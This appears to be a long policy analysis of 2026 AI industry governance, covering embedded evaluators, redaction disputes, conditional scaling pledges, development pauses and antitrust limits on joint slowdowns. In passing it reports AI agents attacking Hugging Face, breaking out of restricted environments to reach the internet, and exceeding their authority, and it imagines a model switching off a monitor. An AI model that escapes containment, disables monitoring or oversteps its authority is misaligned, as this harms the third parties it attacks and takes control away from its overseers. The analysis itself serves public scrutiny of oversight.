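Suppose an OpenAI engineer who isn't on the approved list sees a model switch off a monitor and writes to Apollo about it. Apollo must bring OpenAI in before discussing it properly with the engineer. It also can't publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This partly protects readers, but not the engineer, who knows that OpenAI will learn of the conversation and that three colleagues recently lost their jobs.

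Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likes the choice of assessors and thinks the investigations are valuable, but argues that the arrangement is clearly not the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented it as support for its White House Accord commitments and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI retreated to the weaker of two promises, but hopes the pilot will lead to more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and asked readers to imagine being an "employee" without Slack.

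OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". The lack of standards is real, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because Altman chose the comparison with employees and anyone can see what an employee can do.

A narrow scope has an advantage, though. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that the models haven't tried to do so during internal use, and each claim could turn out to be false. A team with full access but no particular question might learn more, or it might form only a general impression that the company could dispute indefinitely.

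### The dispute over publication

The two companies' public statements in September were more generous than their private demands. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said Reuters' description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

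OpenAI also told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood had lacked that right during the summer pilot, so either the policy was new or OpenAI had made an exception to it. Earlier, when METR and Redwood wrote up the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters. The researchers said the changes left their main conclusions intact. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, wide access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

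METR published its proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet the demand on redactions. Apollo's terms at OpenAI also meet much of that demand, but the rules on talking to staff fall far short of the private interviews METR wanted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed in November what redaction means in practice. It opens with a warning that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. Readers get the conclusions but can't have another evaluator check the missing evidence. They might well want a second opinion, because METR added that much of that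 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, since the evidence that best explains a company's speed is probably what its rivals would most like to copy. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how many would have been necessary for safety alone.

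*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to care about this even if every evaluator is honest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Accountants can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because they broadly agree on how to read receipts. AI evaluators are still working out what counts as evidence, and other researchers can't help them if they see only the evaluators' conclusions.

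### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who examines them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units companies use to charge for model use. Accenture fits these conditions less well because it also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude.

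Goodfire's position as an assessor at OpenAI is unusual too. Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is a good sign for its independence, but OpenAI could try to buy it again.

METR also depends on companies to invite it back, and a company that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next year. An American nuclear plant couldn't drop the industry's institute this way, because it had to be a member to get insurance. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR signed with both, so such a rule evidently doesn't apply to whole organisations. If it did, companies would be dividing up a small supply of specialists, and no evaluator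 could directly compare one developer's practices with another's.

### What the companies have paid so far

Hosting evaluators probably takes little staff time. Employees have to find them desks, explain unfamiliar code and check drafts for secrets, and at OpenAI they also had to accompany the summer visitors. Neither company has published the hours, but six visitors can't take up much staff time at a company with thousands of employees.

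Leaks could do far more harm, and the companies have some reason to worry about them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that in May they had tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it spent more on security afterwards. No leak from an embedded evaluator has been reported, but the companies have accepted that risk.

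The clearest drawback for a company that lets outside evaluators in is embarrassment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported that the company's progress had sped up, two months after Anthropic's chief executive had asked the industry to slow down. Some investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, but the doubts about its early-warning threshold are harder to see as good publicity. OpenAI was similarly embarrassed by the Hugging Face investigation and the summer pilot, both of which it had agreed to before Altman's promise.

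There is no public sign that an embedded evaluator has delayed a release at either company, and the published terms don't give evaluators the power to do so. The best-documented change in a company's conduct also came from the summer pilot. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, though they hadn't checked the fixes. If OpenAI wouldn't have found those flaws on its own, outside evaluation improved its monitoring. But the review ended a month before the September promise, so it wasn't a result of that promise.

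### What made them do it

The White House Accord can't have caused the promises, because the companies made them 17 days before anyone signed it. Its deadline for hiring an auditor, which the White House announced on 3 December, didn't hurry either company into its agreements. The accord may have affected what OpenAI did in between, since OpenAI's November programme could satisfy the accord's loose auditor requirement while falling short of Altman's pledge. When a joint pledge requires less than a member has already promised, that member has an easier standard to cite. Without the accord, however, OpenAI might have taken longer to sign any outside evaluator.

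Anthropic's own initiative explains more. It had worked with METR for about a year before METR published its assessment in November. According to McCandlish, Anthropic began arranging that assessment earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to accelerate. OpenAI had also made some progress in this direction on its own. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which OpenAI published, had already described outside assessments as critical, and the summer pilot was a step towards embedding outside evaluators.

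Altman made his promise on the same day as Amodei, which looks like one rival matching another and fits Amodei's older theory that competitors copy careful practices. But although OpenAI copied the promise within a day, two months later it had copied only some of the terms. Companies seem to match each other quickly on what the public can easily compare, such as whether they have promised to admit evaluators, and more slowly on details such as whether those evaluators can read Slack.

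Political pressure was also present throughout. Altman spoke after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed legislators, and California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the only evidence it quotes is a statement that the assessments support the accord. The lawsuit can't have prompted the programme, because OpenAI was already arguing with evaluators over publication in early October. Fear of lawsuits and legislation could have influenced OpenAI much earlier, though, and may have influenced Anthropic too. The dates don't show whether the companies acted out of that fear or out of a sincere wish to know what their models were doing.

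The accord's other four signatories, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, would help to distinguish these explanations. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in early 2026, and xAI has given METR access to its models, so at least three have some experience with outside evaluation. All four have also promised to hire auditors, but they needn't offer them employee-like access. If they offer it anyway, competitors are probably copying Anthropic. If they hire auditors on the narrowest terms the accord allows, the accord is setting the standard. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027, when OpenAI will have to decide whether to give the next team something closer to what Altman described.

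## Slowing or stopping development: who has done it, and whether jointly

Stopping work costs a developer much more than hosting evaluators, because the company keeps paying for chips and researchers while its rivals carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic still both stopped some of their work in 2026. By then, each had changed its written policy to make its response to a dangerous model depend partly on what rivals did.

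### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

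Suppose a rival releases a model that will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if a user repeats the request, while OpenAI is holding back a similar model until its filters work better. The case for releasing OpenAI's model is that people can already get the instructions from the rival, so waiting prevents little harm. The case against is that a second model with weak filters gives an attacker another chance, and that OpenAI would be deciding whether the extra risk is meaningful when it wants to release the model.

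The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). If every developer had a similar clause, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry. However, the promise to stay more protective would keep the other developers' standards somewhat above those of the company that made the release.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a 2023 promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral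 commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

What is left of the promise to delay is now in an appendix on competitors. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
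| Every close rival can argue strongly that its own models are contained | To delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival can't make that argument | No promise to delay |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The row about a careless rival shows a gap in the appendix, in the situation where a race would be most dangerous. The promise to match careful rivals is also hard to trigger, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them. If there were four close rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all four did would be only 41%.

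A conditional promise can still have value. In the repeated game, companies stay cautious because each would respond if the other raced. A company is also more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind, so rivals may have more reason to believe it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, though the group's initial reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

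The critics' best point is that Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but a constraint works by removing that flexibility. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports Anthropic's answer that it had always expected to revise the policy as the field changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix on competitors.

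These changes are also in tension with the Seoul pledge, in which both companies promised not to develop or deploy a model that was too risky. That promise didn't depend on what rivals did. Anthropic's new policy lets it continue even if the industry's models together pose a high risk, because its own add relatively little. It must publish that reasoning, and if the argument is central to the decision, its board and the trust that helps choose the board must approve. The Seoul pledge let each company revise its own thresholds, so Anthropic could reconcile the two by saying that its threshold now concerns added risk. Either way, the joint pledge didn't stop two of its leading signatories from making their policies depend on what rivals do.

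### The pauses of 2026

| When | Company | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Lifted task by task |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | The attack, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had Critical cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
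| August | OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Apparently, its own models' break-ins during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
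| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authority in tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Open-ended |
| November | Anthropic | Its own decision to slow down | The start of pretraining for a new model | At least six weeks, to January |

An internal research model running with reduced safeguards was the main cause of the July attack, according to OpenAI's account. Delaying a release wouldn't have prevented the attack, so OpenAI had to stop work inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, including tighter isolation of risky programs and wider monitoring. The company wrote that the response had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

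Monitoring continues to use computing power after training resumes. OpenAI estimated that it needs about a fifth as much as the model use being monitored. For a task that runs all year, that could exceed the computing power given up in a two-week pause. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pause "did not halt all research". The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

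The September halt covered more. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the halt to different incidents, but OpenAI's later statements support IANS's account.

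OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the finding that some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had exploited and resumed training on 1 October. The pause therefore had a definite purpose, and the escapes are good evidence that the systems needed repair.

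Any rival that also wanted to stop would have struggled to match OpenAI's dates. When IANS reported the halt on 27 September, it had already lasted a week and had four days left. OpenAI did not disclose that it had resumed until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that waited for that disclosure would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

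Together, the August and September pauses stopped reinforcement learning on OpenAI's leading models for 25 days, nearly a third of the time between the July attack and 1 October. That is a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested in February that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI did slow down alone for weeks at a time, but these pauses are not evidence that a company could do so for a year.

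In a different kind of delay, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions, so the delay may have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it appears. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended some training environments and outside evaluations, but this suspension was also limited to the riskier parts of its work.

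No coalition is on record as requiring any of these pauses. The Frontier Model Forum has no published power to order one. The White House Accord came nine days after the September halt began and doesn't limit the speed of development. The closest the year came to a joint pause was in August, when Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted risky work, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own models. OpenAI didn't mention waiting for anyone in its August post, and neither company announced that it would stay paused as long as the other did.

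### Calls to slow down together

Meanwhile, the companies' leaders had been calling for something more ambitious. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. In August, OpenAI explained its pause by citing the attack, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its own research, but did not cite the letter. In September, Amodei linked to the letter's website when he named the aim of his own plan.

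His essay addresses an old objection to pauses, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so there was little to study. Today's models fail in ways researchers can learn from, and he argues that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

The essay's commitments fall far short of a slowdown of a year or two. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to embedded evaluators. Limits on the speed of progress would come from an agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government support for some of it to overcome legal obstacles. Governments would then try to reach a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

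Altman and Musk responded the same day, and Day (2026) quotes them in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* gives more detail about what they offered, and Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis was also supportive.

| Who | Position on slowing together | What it committed the company to |
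|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Embedded evaluators |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed, but thought research was unlikely to slow | Nothing specific |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Expressed support | Nothing specific |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Thought developers already had reason enough to be careful | Nothing |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed | Nothing |

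Nobody in the table promised to delay a particular model by a specific length of time, even on condition that the others did the same. Such a promise would have carried little risk for anyone who expected a rival to refuse, and it would have put the rival in an awkward position. They may have held back out of legal caution, but as a result the supporters never had to find out whether they agreed on how much to slow down.

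Musk's version would be easier for companies to accept, because he suggested they could continue research while withholding new abilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse released models, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which came from a model that OpenAI had never released.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own speed at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares. If every company halves its speed, the leader stays ahead for longer. A leader can therefore sincerely fear the technology and still gain from a common limit, while a company trying to catch up loses its chance. Financial interests may also shape opposition to a slowdown, since Nvidia sells more chips when developers train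 more models.

Anthropic's self-interest would be easier to discount if the company had proposed a limit that restricted the leading developer most, such as one that applied only to the most capable model at any time, but Amodei's plan isn't that detailed. Governments didn't encourage a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Given these reactions, an executive could endorse joint slowing in September without much risk of having to do it soon.

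### What a joint pause would involve

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) worked out a scheme with the missing details three years earlier. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
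4. Developers study the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Each resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 followed much of this outline. It found preliminary evidence of Critical cyber abilities, paused a good deal of work on the model, tightened its safeguards and resumed parts of the work as they met the new standard. It also told the public, so rivals knew. But no rival announced that it was stopping similar work in response, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough.

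A company has less to lose by admitting a bad result if its rivals pause too. Suppose OpenAI is two months ahead of Google and finds a danger that takes six weeks to fix. If it pauses alone, its lead shrinks to about two weeks. If Google pauses the same kind of work for the same six weeks, OpenAI keeps its two-month lead, though it still loses six weeks of sales.

Google, though, now has to pause work because of a problem in another developer's model. It may reasonably ask for proof that its own model is likely to have the same ability, and for a pause that covers only related work. A discovery about cyberattacks, for example, is a poor reason to stop training a translation model. The scheme also gives every developer a reason to test less thoroughly, because what a test finds could halt its own work and that of others.

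Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which address these problems to different degrees. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could agree in advance on the conditions for pausing. They could also have a single auditor test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails, which would make it harder to avoid an unwelcome test. Or a law could require both the tests and the pause, so that no developer could gain by staying out. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially in competition law.

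In 2026 the industry had about half of the weakest version in place. Individual developers tested their models and paused, sometimes under public pressure, but that pressure fell on the company whose model had misbehaved. The second version would require companies to agree on which tests count and how to notify rivals of the results. Frontier Model Forum members could send the warning under their information-sharing agreement, but they haven't published any promise about what they would do on receiving one.

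### Why the companies paused alone

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that it had security holes to fix. After an agent escaped in September, OpenAI paused, searched for similar weaknesses, repaired them and restarted, much as an airline grounds its fleet after finding a crack in one plane's wing and flies again once the inspections are done. If OpenAI had wanted to slow progress for its own sake, it might have stayed paused after the repairs.

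OpenAI's own framework probably had some influence in August. The 2025 version required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, so once OpenAI saw signs that Astra might have reached that level, continuing as before would have been hard to defend. OpenAI also didn't invoke its clause about careless rivals. This is evidence that a company's published policy can constrain it, at least for a few weeks. The Seoul pledge had only a little to do with this, because OpenAI had a framework before it signed.

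Fear of legal liability would also have given OpenAI a reason to slow or stop development. Its agents had got into other people's computers, and by late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A second break-in would have looked far worse in court, because the company would have known of the danger and carried on.

Pressure from government is harder to assess. The attack alarmed legislators, and a company that stops by itself may hope to avoid being ordered to stop. But the president opposed a slowdown, and no public record shows an agency ordering OpenAI or Anthropic to pause. Political pressure is therefore more plausible as a reason the companies announced their pauses so prominently than as their main reason for pausing.

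The repair explanation fits Anthropic's postponed pretraining run less well. The company presented the delay as a step towards slower progress, and no particular break-in seems to have forced it. It is the best candidate for a delay that a developer chose in order to slow progress, although outsiders can't verify the original start date. Anthropic didn't make the new date depend on any rival's.

A pause by a company whose own models had shown no problems would be better evidence of whether coalitions bind their members. If OpenAI reported another dangerous ability and Google then held back a similar model that had passed Google's tests, the need for repairs or fear of lawsuits would not easily explain Google's decision.

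## Competition law, rival firms and the effect on regulation

If Google did hold back a model after a warning from OpenAI, its lawyers would want to know whether the two companies had agreed to it beforehand. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) lets a company slow down on its own for any reason but restricts what it can promise its rivals. Dario Amodei has argued that this restriction obstructs a joint slowdown. Critics reply that the largest developers want permission to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree not to compete.

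### Joint testing and joint pauses

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend them by pointing to the good they do.

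Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic sign a contract to test each other's models for dangerous knowledge of viruses. They share methods and results, but not their prices or release dates. Felstead considers such testing unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects it further by requiring courts to judge contracts for joint research and testing under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a project can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss.

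The two companies, whose 2025 exercise depended on goodwill, may soon have such a contract. Fladgate reported in October 2026 that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, with guarantees that neither would keep the other's data.

Now suppose they add a clause requiring both companies to stop training for six weeks if either's model fails the virus test. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as a limit on output. The research statute wouldn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead examined the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed and found that the risk depends largely on how a pause comes about.

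| How the pause comes about | Risk under American law | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Low | There is no agreement |
| Developers agree on it in advance | High | It looks like a limit on output |
| A shared auditor's finding stops everyone | Substantial, but easier to defend | One company's failed test still halts another's work, though an independent auditor and objective tests help |
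| A law requires it | None | The companies are obeying the law |

Good motives probably wouldn't make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore advises companies that a joint promise to slow down is much riskier than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

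European law sets a similar limit. Article 101 of the EU treaty specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development", a phrase that fits an AI slowdown fairly well. Regulators don't need to find a formal agreement either. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official, speaking about pricing algorithms, said concerted practices or exchanges of information are enough.

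A case about diesel cars shows that competition law allows some cooperation between rivals and forbids other kinds. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. But the Commission told the carmakers that some of their other cooperation was acceptable, including standardising the filler neck for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

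The EU can also approve a restriction that brings technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient machines. An agreement not to sell AI models without certain safeguards would resemble that one. A pause on all new models would be harder to justify, because it would delay the safe ones too.

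### The waiver Anthropic asked for

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the American government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Holland & Knight note that he also suggested limits on the computing power developers use for training and on the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver for conversations would mostly cover things companies can already do and might not cover such limits. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

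Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, and he objected mainly to combining regulation with an exemption. A company that asks for rules that make the market harder to enter, and also for permission to coordinate with its rivals, could face less competition from both newcomers and established firms. A month earlier, he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

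Few antitrust specialists supported an exemption. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, said existing law was good enough. Chris Lehane of OpenAI also saw no need for his company to get a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Most of the specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what companies may do. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

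The agencies have been slow to provide that explanation. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September Stanley Woodward, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update a 2014 statement that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

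An update along those lines would reassure a developer that wanted to warn its rivals about a jailbreak. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 approach doesn't necessarily settle whether companies can coordinate release dates or the pace of development. On 3 December the Justice Department announced new AI guidance, but STL.News's *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes, not on what rivals may agree to do.

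### Does the law keep coalitions shallow?

Coordinating on AI safety carries a real legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges an unlawful agreement to slow development and cites the executives' public support for the essay. The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous.

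Filing a lawsuit doesn't prove that an agreement existed, and American courts require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike. But an executive whose statement of support has led to a lawsuit against the company will hesitate to go further and offer a two-month pause if a rival does the same. Reassurance from officials offers limited protection, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views.

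The companies were also slow to test how much the law allows. On 17 September Woodward said that any developer with a concern would get a meeting but that nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That was only five days after the essay, and Koenig's report suggests that companies made contact over the following weeks. They could also use the Justice Department's business review procedure, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it would expect to challenge it. They would need a plan with tests, dates and conditions for resuming work, and no developer has published one.

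Legal uncertainty matters less when companies are keen to cooperate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reportedly shared information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, although the Frontier Model Forum thought the legal position needed clarifying. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief declined to discuss the information sharing specifically but said his division was monitoring the AI industry, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

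Many of the missing commitments don't require agreement between rivals. Anthropic could promise to publish its auditor's findings in full. Google could sign a contract to pay a charity $50 million if it released a model without outside testing. Meta could give a year's notice before weakening its safety framework. The companies could also lobby together for a law requiring them all to pause, because American courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

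If a coalition expelled a developer and persuaded cloud companies not to serve it, the developer could sue, alleging an illegal boycott. Courts have given American stock exchanges some immunity from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises their rules, but an AI standards body without government oversight could not count on the same protection.

Competition law is therefore a good explanation for why developers have no joint limit on speed, and a partial explanation for why their coalitions have no strong sanctions. It doesn't explain why companies have individually promised so little about publishing audits or accepting penalties for broken promises.

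### Who would bear the cost

Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for them. If the delay prevented a disaster, many of the people it protected would not be customers. Antitrust law is poorly suited to weighing that protection against the harm to customers, because courts applying it consider mainly the effects on competition. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety.

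Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American companies of using safety as cover for a "cartel". He wrote that a few "commercially aligned companies" could not be allowed to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

A slowdown that affected only the leaders would probably help Cohere. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each delayed a model by three months, Cohere could sell its own models in the meantime and narrow the gap. Companies outside a cartel often benefit this way. Gomez's charge makes more sense as an objection to rules that also bind outsiders, because the leaders can more easily afford to comply.

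Suppose a rule requiring outside evaluation costs every developer $20 million a year, including paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. The larger company may welcome the rule despite the expense, because it burdens smaller rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Amodei's request that governments require other developers to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do itself.

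Il Foglio also cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition. The newspaper suggests that Anthropic is playing both parts. That is possible, but a profit motive doesn't show that the safety argument is wrong, just as the bootleggers' profits don't show that a Sunday ban fails to reduce drunkenness.

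Gomez doesn't oppose all rules. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he considers the risks real and wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry. But he has a stake in how strict the rules are. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded, so strict requirements might force the company to change more than its rivals.

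Lawfare reports that Amodei answers the charge of protecting Anthropic by saying regulation should spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. Exempting them would solve much of the problem with fixed costs, but it would help less with a challenger that was about to catch up, because its costs would jump as it became a serious competitor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises concerns about such newcomers and about openly released models. But if a small company built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, its size would be a poor reason to exempt it.

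### Do pledges keep laws away?

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) explains how companies can prevent a law by doing part of what it would require. In their model, companies first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If the companies have already done enough, citizens don't campaign, because the further improvement from a law isn't worth the effort.

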